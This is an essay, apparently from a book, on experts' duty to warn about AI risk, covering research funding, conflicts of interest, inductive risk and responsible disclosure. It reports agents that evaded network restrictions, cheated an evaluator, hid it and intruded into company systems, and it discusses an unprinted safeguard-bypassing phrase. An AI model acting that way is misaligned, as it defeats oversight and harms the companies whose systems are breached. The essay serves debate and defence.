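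## Whether public funding creates a duty to warn

An AI company can decline to renew an evaluator's contract, but it cannot stop the salary of a professor paid from taxes. Many people think professors owe the public something for that security. If they do, a publicly funded expert who sees a catastrophic AI risk may have a stronger duty to warn than an equally knowledgeable expert paid by a private foundation. Scientists and politicians have argued since the Second World War about what the public should get for its research money, usually by appealing to a "social contract for science".

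### The social contract for science

Nobody signed this contract. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had run American military research during the war, sent the president a report called *Science, the Endless Frontier*. It asked for regular public money for basic research in universities, which the United States had never provided. Bush argued that science advances through "the free play of free intellects" working on whatever makes them curious (reissued by NSF, 2023). Under his plan, a new funding agency would answer to the president and Congress, but researchers would choose their own problems.

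*The social contract for science and the value-free ideal* (Douglas and Branch, 2024) explains that, in return for funding research, the public would get new products, better health and military security once other people had applied it. Scientists doing basic research had no further responsibility for its effects, a view Bridgman defended. The original bargain therefore gave scientists no duty to warn and, if anything, excused them from one.

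Jane Lubchenco, an environmental scientist, proposed different terms in a presidential address to the AAAS, which *Science* published in 1998. *Delivering On Science's Social Contract* (Lubchenco 2017) describes these terms: scientists who accept public funding must create new knowledge and also "share it widely with transparency and humility". This comes much closer to a duty to warn. But Lubchenco asks only that more scholars address the public and that the rest support them, because not all scholars are good at it.

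In *Was Science's Social Contract "Just a Myth"?* (Issues in Science and Technology), Heather Douglas calls science's old social contract "a useful myth" that was "corrosive". She wants to replace it with one that includes minimum responsibilities, and she told The Irish Times that the main one would be "don't make the world worse". That rule covers the effects of scientists' own work, so a professor who says nothing about a company's dangerous model does not break it. A duty to warn about other people's systems would have to come from somewhere else, such as the general responsibilities that Douglas thinks scientists share with everybody.

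Another problem is treating scientists' duties as a contract at all. *Beyond the Social Contract Myth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the parties to a contract owe each other nothing beyond its terms, although scientists surely have other obligations. This objection has become more pressing because the US federal government has cut research funding so far that *Perspectives on Science's "Social Contract"*, in the same journal, calls the contract "clearly defunct". If the duty to warn depended on the contract, an epidemiologist who lost her grant in the cuts could see an outbreak begin and have no duty to tell anyone. Hardly anyone would accept that. Still, public money might strengthen a duty that has another basis, and there are four arguments that it does.

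### Four arguments from public money

The argument from repayment is that taxpayers paid for much of the expert's education and research, anyone who accepts a large benefit owes a fair return, and a warning is a fitting return when the public is in danger. Peter Gluckman, a former chief science adviser to New Zealand's prime minister, states the general idea in *Science must reinforce its social contract*, where he writes that "in return for support, science demonstrates its value to society".

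But taxpayers also support dairy farmers and opera singers, who owe nobody a warning. A professor already gives something back through the teaching and research that her salary pays for, and if she owes more, she could give better lectures. A duty based on funding would also, oddly, be much stronger for a physicist with a ten-million-pound laboratory than for a mathematician who needs only a desk, even if they knew the same things about AI. Vannevar Bush did want students on his proposed scholarships to serve in return, by joining a national science reserve that the government could call on in a crisis. These students would have agreed to that condition, but most researchers have agreed to nothing of the kind.

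The public might have a claim to the knowledge that publicly funded research produces. People are normally entitled to what they have paid for, and they cannot use knowledge of a danger until somebody tells them. The argument works well for a scientist whose grant pays her to study whether chatbots can help terrorists, because the public paid for the finding she would be hiding if she stayed silent.

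Most grants, however, fund research on something other than AI. In *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the political scientist David Guston traces the idea of a social contract partly to the actual grants and contracts that governments made with researchers. A grant usually names a project. A mathematician may have studied prime numbers with public money for thirty years and learned about AI by trying out chatbots in the evenings. The public is entitled to her theorems, which she has published, but it did not pay for her views on AI. People's strongest claim to know about a risk also doesn't seem to come from having paid for the research. If a chemist finds poison in a village well, the villagers are entitled to hear about it because they drink the water, regardless of who bought her test kit.

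The argument from delegation is that voters cannot test AI models themselves, so they pay other people to look out for danger. Anyone who accepts that task, knowing that others rely on her, must either do it or tell them she won't. This is the strongest of the four arguments, and it fits the staff of safety institutes well, but it covers few professors. Douglas's *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) divides research into six kinds, partly to clarify what scientists owe and to whom. Scientists doing "mission-directed" research work on a practical problem, usually under a government agency, and put it before anything else they find interesting. "Curiosity-based" research has no such mission, and Douglas thinks the public should fund it because people care about knowledge, even with no promise of practical benefits. Of these two kinds of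 grant, only a mission-directed one could make an expert responsible for spotting AI dangers.

Public funding may matter because it makes an expert easier to trust. A professor who doesn't need AI companies' money has less reason to flatter them, so people are more likely to believe her. If they rely on her word for their safety, she should not let her silence mislead them. The objection is that public funding is only one way to be independent of industry. A retired engineer who lives on her savings may be freer than a professor whose university hopes to win a government AI centre. On this argument, the engineer's duty is at least as strong as the professor's, even though she receives no public money.

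### Four experts who know the same thing

Comparing four imaginary computer scientists can separate the effect of funding from that of an advisory role. Each of them, trying out a popular chatbot at home, discovers a short phrase that switches off its safeguards against helping with biological weapons. They have the same evidence, skill and contacts, and each could report the flaw in an evening. None of their grants relates to AI safety. They differ only in who pays them and in whether they sit on a committee that advises the government about AI.

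| | Advises the government | Has no advisory role |
|---|---|---|
| **Public funding** | Ruth | Tom |
| **Private funding** | Nadia | Owen |

All four must tell the developer or a safety institute. Being paid by a foundation would not excuse Owen, just as having gone to a private school would not excuse a passer-by who left a child drowning in a pond.

Tom's and Owen's duties might differ if warning required more of them. Suppose the developer ignores the first report, and getting anyone else to act would take three months of unpaid work. If that would otherwise be too much to ask of Tom, his grant for work on image recognition hardly seems enough to oblige him to do it, though some readers may feel that he owes the public a little more after twenty years of its support. If the danger is grave enough to oblige Tom regardless of his funding, it obliges Owen too.

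The advisory role makes a clearer difference. The committee relies on Ruth and Nadia to mention dangers that ministers do not know to ask about. If it is about to report that chatbot safeguards work, they have to object, whereas Tom and Owen may never hear of the report. They should also be willing to give up more than an evening, because they have accepted responsibility for the quality of the advice. Nadia has these duties even though her living comes from a foundation, and even if she sits on the committee unpaid, just as a volunteer lifeguard who has agreed to watch a beach has a duty to stay there.

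Changing what the grants are for has much the same effect as giving someone an advisory role. If a research council pays Tom to test chatbot safeguards for the public, he must report what he finds and follow it up. Owen has the same duty if his foundation pays him to do that job and announces it, so that the public relies on him too. Their duty comes from the task they accepted, and the source of the money matters only as evidence of what that task was.

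Public money does seem to make two smaller differences. First, it matters when the danger is minor. Suppose Tom's research shows that a chatbot often gets train times wrong. Nobody needs rescuing, but the public paid for the study and is entitled to its results, while Owen's foundation might reasonably let him leave the same results unpublished. This difference matters less as the danger becomes more serious, because Owen would have to speak anyway. Second, if only one of them needs to do an unpleasant job and both would do it equally well, the public's long support for Tom is a fair reason to ask him.

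### Money that pulls the other way

Grants, computing credits and the hope of a job can all make an expert reluctant to criticise the company that offers them. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) measured some of this funding by examining 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, 10% of the papers acknowledged funding from large technology companies, 51% acknowledged public or non-profit funding, and the rest declared none. The industry's share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are a few years old, and they exclude any funding that authors did not acknowledge.

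They also leave out past jobs, consulting and future employment. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites 2020 research that found a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for a big technology company or taken money from one. An earlier study cited by Gnewuch and Ruas found that 59% of papers on the ethical and social effects of AI in leading journals had at least one author with such ties. That figure is more worrying, since one would expect to find warnings in those papers.

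A company can benefit from its research grants without corrupting anyone. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds only researchers whose views already suit it and then leaves them alone. Those researchers publish more, win promotion and train more students, while researchers whose work might embarrass the company get less done. As a result, the public hears fewer warnings than it would if the money were given out by lottery. An expert in such a field therefore can't treat her colleagues' lack of concern as good evidence that there is nothing to worry about.

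Companies also have resources that academics need. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* identifies these as computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers. A professor who runs her experiments on free computing credits may depend on a company more than her list of grants suggests, because she could not do the research without them.

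Philanthropies pay for much of the independent work on AI safety. The research group Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists $22.7 million from the philanthropy Coefficient Giving in October 2026. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that the safety research group FAR.AI raised over $30 million in 2025. Coefficient was among its main supporters, along with a fund supported by the AI companies' Frontier Model Forum. Another philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave away about $34 million in 2025, 86% of it for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

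Philanthropic money can bias research through the selection of researchers, just as industry money can, but in the opposite direction. The Survival and Flourishing Fund exists to reduce the risk of global catastrophe, so it has good reason to choose researchers who take that risk seriously. A researcher who concluded that the danger was small might fear for her next grant. Other donors have mixed aims. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes Schmidt Sciences as funding safety research while putting more emphasis on beneficial AI and on making AI more capable. None of this shows that philanthropy has distorted any particular warning, but someone who checks a sceptic's funding should also check an alarmed expert's.

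Public money is not always safer than private money. Recent American cuts show how quickly a government can withdraw funding, and in 2026 the US government also fired the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF. There is no sign that warnings about AI prompted either action, but a government that wants to lead the world in AI may not welcome warnings from its own grant holders that the technology is dangerous.

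Public funders have good reason not to enforce a duty to warn by making it a condition of their grants. Douglas (2023), in *Structuring Institutions for Responsible and Accountable Science*, argues that institutions should punish scientists only for breaking precise rules, such as the rule against inventing data. "Don't make the world worse" is too vague to punish people under, and a committee that heard complaints under such a rule would give politicians a way to punish scientists for unwelcome results. A condition that grant holders must warn of serious AI dangers would be just as vague. Officials could use it against a researcher who kept quiet about a foreign company's model and overlook one who kept quiet about a domestic company's. Douglas would rather help scientists meet such responsibilities, which in this case might mean giving a worried researcher someone to consult about whom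 to tell.

### When an expert takes industry money

Industry funding does not remove the duty to warn. Suppose a company paid for Owen's last project. He still knows how to switch off the chatbot's safeguards, and the people a weapon might kill never agreed to his grant. If the funding cancelled his duty, a company could free every expert in the field from the duty to warn about its products by funding them all.

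Funding can add to an expert's duty to warn if it pays for work that makes the dangerous system possible, since she then becomes one of the system's creators. A grant for research on prime numbers does not add to that duty. But an expert who receives any substantial payment from an AI company has a duty to disclose it when she speaks about AI risk, whether she is reassuring or warning people, because her listeners need to know about it to judge what she says. The duty to disclose also covers interests that would make her too alarmed, such as shares in a firm that sells safety tests.

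Researchers often fail to declare such interests. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that readers could identify an industry tie from the published article in 20% of cases, but public records revealed ties that could have been disclosed in 49%. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises a paper on AI policy for omitting the company affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, one of whom was a vice president at Meta. Philosophers now have this problem too. UC Irvine's *Philosophers call for their journals to require conflict of interest disclosures* (2026) quotes Cailin O'Connor, a leader of the petition for disclosure, as saying in July 2026 that there had been "much, much more connection between industry and philosophy" in the past five years.

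Hiding a financial tie also harms colleagues who have none. In a survey described by ProMarket, only 2% of the economists thought their academic peers disclosed conflicts of interest adequately. When readers can't tell who has a conflict, they trust everyone less, including researchers who took no money. An AI expert who conceals a company grant may therefore make people less willing to listen to an independent colleague later.

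How much a declared tie to a company weakens an expert's warning depends on what the company wants the public to hear. If a company funds a professor and she says that its model is unsafe, she is speaking against her own interests, which should make her more believable. If she says that AI in general will soon be unimaginably powerful, a suspicious listener may take it for advertising. She deserves the most suspicion if she says that the company's model is safe.

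If people are unlikely to believe an expert, her warning will probably do less good, which weakens the case for giving it herself. She can still pass her evidence to someone without the tie, or disclose the tie and support other people's warning, as Tao did with the mathematicians' letter.

Companies can also fund experts without choosing them. Douglas supports a proposal by the philosopher Julian Reiss for products that need official approval, such as drugs. Companies would pay a fee to an independent institute, which would find researchers without industry ties to run the tests, and regulators would accept no other studies as evidence. If governments required the same for AI models, developers would pay for the tests but could not replace an evaluator who had criticised them.

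## How likely a danger must be before an expert should warn

An institute independent of industry that tested AI models would still have to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be before it warned anyone. The harm might come first if it waited for proof, but officials would soon stop reading its warnings if it passed on every suspicion. Scientists face a similar choice whenever they decide whether the evidence for a claim is good enough, and philosophers have argued since the 1950s about how they should make it.

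### The cost of each error

Evidence never proves a claim completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that this judgement depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we would want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. Philosophers now discuss this problem as inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

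Many scientists and philosophers resisted this idea. Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers had tried to justify scientific claims by reason and evidence alone, partly to keep science above the brutal cultural differences of the 1930s and 1940s. Rudner replied that justifying scientific claims already involved values. For example, statisticians commonly accept a one-in-twenty chance of a certain kind of error, but no theory shows that this is the right number. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that their bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not insisted on being surer.

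A company that calls its model safe is making a claim like the one about the drug. An expert who says the model may be dangerous can speak on weaker evidence, because she would usually do less harm if she were wrong. But patients could die if a false warning led a government to shut down a harmless system that hospitals relied on.

In 2000 Douglas extended the argument using studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers on several occasions and disagreed about how many showed cancer. Classifying a borderline slide as cancerous raises the risk of a false alarm, while classifying it as healthy raises the risk of missing a real danger. AI evaluators face the same difficulty when they read a record of a model's behaviour and cannot tell whether the model sabotaged a test or merely failed it. They make many small decisions about which mistake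 would be worse before they calculate how often the model commits sabotage.

### Whether to report only the probability

Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, thought Rudner was wrong to assume that a scientist's job is to accept or reject claims. In his view, scientists should only say how probable claims are. Suppose a test makes it fairly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Whether that is probable enough depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the scientist who ran the test may not know. She should therefore report the probability and leave the decision to whoever will use the vaccine.

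The same division of labour looks attractive for AI. If an expert tells a minister there is a 2% chance of a disaster, the minister can weigh that risk against the government's other concerns. An expert who says only that AI is too dangerous has already made that judgement for the minister, perhaps without the minister noticing.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the claim that the probability has that value, and so has still had to decide that the evidence was strong enough. That doesn't seem to follow, since you can be 80% sure that the ice on a lake will hold without first accepting any claim about your own confidence. But before an expert sends a figure to a minister, she has to decide when to stop checking it, and how long she checks should depend on what would happen if she were wrong.

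Douglas's slides support a stronger answer to Jeffrey, because in her example the value judgements come before anyone works out a probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, adds that advisers also have to make such judgements because of the format in which they must report their results. Suppose a government form allows only "low", "medium" and "high", and an adviser's estimate falls near a boundary. She has to round it up or down, and it would be odd to do so without thinking about which error would hurt people more.

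Jeffrey's view also leaves open whether the expert should contact the minister at all. In his own theory, a rational person chooses between actions by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. He imagines a skater who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and who would enjoy skating as much as she would hate a soaking. She should skate. An expert deciding whether to warn likewise needs an estimate of how likely the danger is and some idea of the stakes. Jeffrey gives good advice about what to put in a warning, but deciding whether to give one requires the kind of value judgement he wanted to leave to others.

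### A worked example

Let *p* be the chance that a danger is real, *L* the number of people it would kill, *C* the cost of precautions that would prevent those deaths, and *k* the chance that a warning leads someone to take the precautions. On average the warning saves *p* × *k* × *L* lives and costs society *k* × *C*. Dividing the cost by the lives gives

*C* ÷ (*p* × *L*)

for each expected life saved. The *k* has cancelled out, so an expert can judge whether the precautions are worth taking without guessing whether anyone will listen to her.

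Suppose the danger would kill a million people and the precautions cost $10 billion.

| Chance that the danger is real | Expected lives saved if someone takes the precautions | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | $1 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $10 million |
| 0.01% | 100 | $100 million |

American government agencies typically approve safety rules that cost up to somewhat over $10 million for each life saved. At a limit of $10 million, the precautions are worth their cost if the danger has at least a 0.1% chance of being real. This threshold depends on the stakes, as Rudner would expect. If the precautions cost $1 trillion, the chance has to be at least 10%. If they cost $10 billion but the danger would kill 100 million people, a chance of one in 100,000 is enough. An expert who waits until she thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not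 will therefore usually have waited far too long.

The chance that anyone listens matters again once we count what the expert gives up to warn. If precautions costing $10 billion would remove a 1% chance of a million deaths, and each life is valued at $10 million, the precautions are worth $100 billion, a net gain of $90 billion. A letter with one chance in ten million of bringing them about is then worth $9,000 on average, which easily justifies an afternoon's work but not the loss of a year's salary. If the expert can raise that chance to one in 100,000, her warning is worth $900,000, and by this arithmetic a year's salary is worth giving up, though a follower of Scanlon could still refuse.

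A persuasive expert also has to be more careful, because the better she is at getting people to act, the more harm she does by demanding precautions that aren't worth taking. At a 0.01% chance, the precautions are worth only $1 billion, so society loses $9 billion if it takes them.

But she could ask for something cheaper, such as a $10 million investigation. Suppose it would show reliably whether the danger was real, and the government would pay for the precautions only if it was. At a 0.01% chance of danger, the expected cost is $10 million for the investigation plus $1 million for precautions, which will probably never be needed. That is $110,000 for each expected life saved, compared with $100 million if the government takes precautions without investigating. Under the limit of $10 million per expected life saved, the investigation is worthwhile even if the danger has only about one chance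 in a million of being real. An expert therefore needs much weaker evidence to ask for an investigation than to ask for precautions.

That works well for a chatbot that may be giving out instructions for a virus, because virologists can test the instructions. It works less well for the fear that people will lose control of AI systems more capable than any that exist today. Nobody knows of a $10 million test that would settle the matter, and a test that took ten years might finish too late.

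The model also assumes that the precautions work completely, when most would only reduce the danger. *C* should include the benefits lost by delaying AI, such as medicines that arrive years later, and an expert on AI risk may not be the best person to estimate those. The model leaves out the loss of trust after a false alarm, which can make people ignore the next warning. It also adds up small risks to many people, which Scanlon's original theory does not allow.

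The model is least reliable when the stakes are enormous. If the danger would kill all eight billion people, $10 billion of precautions would be worth buying even if the chance of it were only about one in eight million. Jeffrey pointed out that Pascal's wager has the same structure, because the prize is so great that even a tiny probability of winning it seems to be enough. But nobody can tell whether the chance of some AI disaster is one in eight million or one in eight billion, and anyone can invent a disaster that might have either probability. Some invented disasters call for opposite precautions. A more advanced AI might kill us all, or we might die of something that only a more advanced AI could have prevented. An expert should have evidence that the danger she fears is more likely than invented ones before she uses this arithmetic.

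### What experts believe

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to estimate 24 kinds of risk from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their minds. 214 of the experts completed all three rounds, held between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

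The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no new precautions. They also estimated the chance if these bodies made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The average answers for some of the risks that worried them most were:

| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
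| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that people did not intend | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with precautions, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy and privacy. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost more than $100 billion and killed nobody would count. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks were already doing more damage than that every year. The 21.5% therefore covers any of these kinds of harm, and the team did not ask separately about the chance that AI kills a million people. Adding the probabilities for different risks could also count the same disaster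 more than once, since it could fall under several headings.

The answers may also be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk probably worry about it more than their colleagues do, and 163 of the 826 people the team invited directly or through colleagues took part. Each participant also rated only risks in their own specialty, and earlier research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions do. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though they used a much stricter definition of catastrophe, about 800 million deaths.

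The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but the team reports that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis. A bank has less obvious reason than an AI company to want a particular answer. The timing is a larger worry. The experts gave their last answers in November 2025, before the rapid progress in mathematics that alarmed the fellows of the Royal Society, so their estimates could be too low.

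An expert may not need to settle whose estimate is right before deciding whether to warn. The lowest tournament figure, a 0.01% chance of 800 million deaths, amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. If $10 billion of precautions could prevent them, the cost would be $125,000 per expected life saved, which even the sceptics should want to pay. If the precautions cost $1 trillion, as a long worldwide slowdown in AI easily might, the cost per life would be $12.5 million at the lowest estimate and about $360,000 at the highest. Whether to pay that much does depend on whose estimate is better. Disagreement about the probability should therefore make an expert careful about what she asks for, but it is a poor reason to say nothing.

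### A warning without a number

The UN's scientific panel on AI, which may inform governments but not tell them what to do, published its first short brief on 21 September 2026. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* concerns an incident at OpenAI. Between May and July, according to the panel's page for the brief, AI agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

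The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, or estimate how likely one is or when it might happen. It also sensibly refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that people will stay in control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), states that the brief separates what the incident shows from what might follow with more capable agents. The release's claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling" is less restrained, and a busy minister could easily take it for a prediction.

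Without a probability, an expert cannot do the calculation above. For such cases, Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's rule of choosing the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The worst result of warning about AI is an expensive false alarm, while the worst result of silence is a catastrophe that someone might have prevented. The rule therefore favours warning, regardless of the evidence. But it would also favour warning about almost any imaginable disaster, so it does not much help an expert choose what to warn about. Even a range as wide as 0.1% to 10% is better than no estimate, because it excludes some responses.

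The panel gave a good reason not to wait for a more precise figure. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) relays the panel's July warning that, by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Rudner's problem therefore applies to the timing of a warning. Waiting for more evidence makes a false alarm less likely but a late warning more likely, and an expert has to judge which would be worse.

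Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel should not have relied on catastrophic risk. They quote its statement that "[n]o reliable estimate of these outcomes' likelihood is available" and object that the panel presents this as a neutral position while using it to justify concern. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company gave them a fixed goal, left harmful shortcuts open and failed to supervise them properly. They conclude that the obvious remedy is to hold OpenAI liable, which can be justified without a contested forecast.

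They have a point, because an expert who can show that a company broke the rules has a stronger case than one who must also persuade people of a future danger. The expert should therefore report the violation first. But liability works by making companies pay for damage, and no company could pay for a million deaths. The panel itself noted that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover. If the same failure could do far more harm in a more capable system, officials need to know that too, and Tucker and colleagues do not show that this is impossible.

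### The argument about tone

On the day the brief came out, some of the panel's members criticised how other people talk about AI risk. A journalist had asked about recent statements, particularly Coxon's. Joelle Barral replied that scientists should try to understand what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate who co-chairs the panel, complained that people describe the risk either as killer robots wiping everyone out or as nothing that matters.

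Her co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, drew a more useful distinction between what scientists know about the risks and what can only be "plausibly extrapolated" from the evidence, where experts still disagree. AI agents are known to have broken into Hugging Face, but the claim that more capable agents could one day escape human control altogether is an extrapolation. An expert may include both in a warning, but she should make clear where the evidence ends. Warnings about catastrophic AI risk nearly always have to include extrapolation, since nobody can observe a catastrophe before it happens.

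None of the three denied that AI might cause a catastrophe. But in China, 陈 (2026) reported their remarks under the headline *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥* ("AI 'doomsday theory' refuted by UN experts"). In the article itself, 陈 claims only that they thought such talk unwise. Experts who criticise the tone of a warning should therefore also say whether they think the danger is real, because readers will otherwise guess.

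Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS News that predictions of AI destroying humanity within a few years were irresponsible and had no basis in science (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*). *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that he put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0% and wanted governments to rely on existing laws instead of writing new ones for AI. He also questioned the motives of the AI leaders who give such warnings, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026).

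Huang is right that Coxon's claim, that AI developers believe the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade", gives the public no evidence to examine. But 0% is also a claim about probability, and a much stronger one than Hubinger's "above 10%". Justifying it would require ruling out every way AI could kill everyone. Someone who thinks the risk is very small can say that instead. Even if the chance by 2030 were 0%, the chance by 2035 could be higher.

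The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, distrusts the warnings for a different reason. He thinks AI companies have imposed the story of human extinction on everyone else by encouraging a belief in brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He finds it strange that a 27-year-old, Coxon, caused a panic by repeating what others had been saying for years, and that journalists assumed the people who make AI must know best. He thinks the proper reply is to challenge this framing rather than argue about the numbers.

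Ball's complaint is a good argument for hearing from independent experts. It applies much less to the mathematicians who wrote to the Royal Society, although they too asked people to take AI executives' warnings seriously. But it cannot replace an argument about how likely the danger is. A company may profit from a frightening story that happens to be true, and governments still have to decide how much to spend on preventing the danger.

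Several people in this dispute have ties to the industry. Huang's company sells the chips that most AI developers depend on, so strict new rules could cost it a lot of money. Barral is an executive at Google DeepMind, so she is not an independent expert, although she sits on an independent panel. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assessed. Barral and Huang asked for less fear, and their employers would gain from a calmer public, but Hubinger gave a warning that could hurt his own employer, Anthropic.

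### Correcting exaggeration

If experts must speak up when people underestimate a danger, they also have some duty to speak up when people exaggerate what AI can do. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues (2026) tell policymakers that the technology industry has "a strong commercial incentive" to overstate the capabilities of its products. The June declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, gives mathematicians a responsibility to explain AI results to the public and put them in context, above all in their own subfields, where few other people can tell whether a result is deep or trivial.

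Suppose a company announces that its model has solved a famous problem, and a specialist recognises that the model has combined two proofs by other people. If she says nothing, investors and ministers may think the model more capable than it is. They may adopt it for work it can't do, or spend money protecting the public from an ability the model doesn't have. Correcting such an announcement usually takes an hour, and she may be one of only twenty people who could do it. The rescue argument supports a duty to correct the error when it could get people hurt, and the ordinary scientific duty to answer false claims supports it even when nobody is in danger.

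The declaration's working group also objects to companies that use particular mathematical tasks to measure their products' general reasoning. The fellows who wrote to Nurse three months later made a similar inference, from what AI could do in mathematics to what it might do in cyberattacks and weapons. The declaration describes AI as it was in May, and the fellows were responding to later developments, so the two groups do not contradict each other. The fellows also treated mathematics as a sign of how fast AI was improving, not as proof that it could already build a weapon. Still, mathematicians who would object to this kind of inference in a company's advertising should be willing to examine it when it is used to support a warning.

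This duty extends to other people's warnings. An expert who knows that a frightening claim about AI is false should correct it, even if she shares the author's general fears and the claim helps her cause. Otherwise she is deceiving people about one danger to protect them from another, and they are entitled to decide for themselves how much to worry. She need not correct every careless remark, just as she need not report every harmless fault in a chatbot. But if a false claim is about to influence a law, and she is one of the few who can tell it is false, she should say so.

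### What an honest warning contains

An honest warning about AI has to separate the danger, its probability and the evidence, and to show which parts the author is qualified to judge. Suppose a mathematician writes to her MP:

> In a few months, AI systems have gone from the level of a good student to solving open problems in my field. I have checked several of the proofs. I expect similar progress in programming, though I know that field less well. I extrapolate from this, with much less confidence, a 0.5% to 5% chance that within five years someone will use AI in an attack that kills more than a million people. A biologist I consulted thinks the chance is below 0.1%, because the laboratory work is so difficult. I have no financial interest in any AI company. I am asking the government to test whether current systems make the laboratory work easier, and a negative result would lower my estimate.

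The letter names a harm and a time limit. Without them, "AI could be catastrophic" might refer to anything from mass unemployment next year to extinction next century. The letter's probability range is wide, but an official can use it, whereas "could" covers everything from one chance in a billion to near certainty. The mathematician also reports the biologist's lower estimate and the reason for it. That may make her letter less frightening, but the MP would probably hear of the disagreement anyway, and would trust her less if she had hidden it.

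She asks for a test rather than a halt to AI research, which suits her uncertainty. If she wanted a halt, she would have to explain why a chance of a few per cent or less justified stopping the research. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by stating exactly what value judgements they have made. Her view that the risk justifies a test is such a judgement, and someone who agrees with her about the probability may still think a test too burdensome.

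An expert who cannot honestly give a probability range can say what would help her find one. That is more useful to an official than a confident number invented to get attention.

### What to leave out

Evidence makes a warning more convincing, but some evidence would also help an attacker. Suppose again that a computer scientist has found a phrase that switches off a chatbot's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If she publishes the phrase, everyone can see that she is right, but anyone who wants a biological weapon can also use it. She can instead send it only to the developer and a government safety institute, which would give the people who can fix the problem everything they need.

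An expert should withhold a detail from the public when publishing it would increase the danger more than it would help people prevent it. That depends on whether the detail is already easy to find, whether the people who have to act can get it privately, and whether anyone can undo the harm if it spreads. Software companies can fix most security flaws, so researchers often encourage them to hurry by setting a deadline, commonly about 90 days, after which they publish. A deadline makes much less sense for instructions that help someone grow a virus, because no company can remove people's vulnerability to the virus in that time. If a developer ignores a report about such instructions, the expert should go to a regulator or a minister. She can also say publicly that the developer has done nothing, without revealing the instructions.

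Sometimes even a vague announcement reveals too much. Attackers who learn that a short phrase defeats the safeguards know that it is worth searching for one. If the developer can fix the flaw within a few days, the expert should normally wait for the fix before announcing anything. If it can't, she has to weigh the chance that her announcement starts a search against the chance that attackers are already searching, which grows the longer the flaw stays open.

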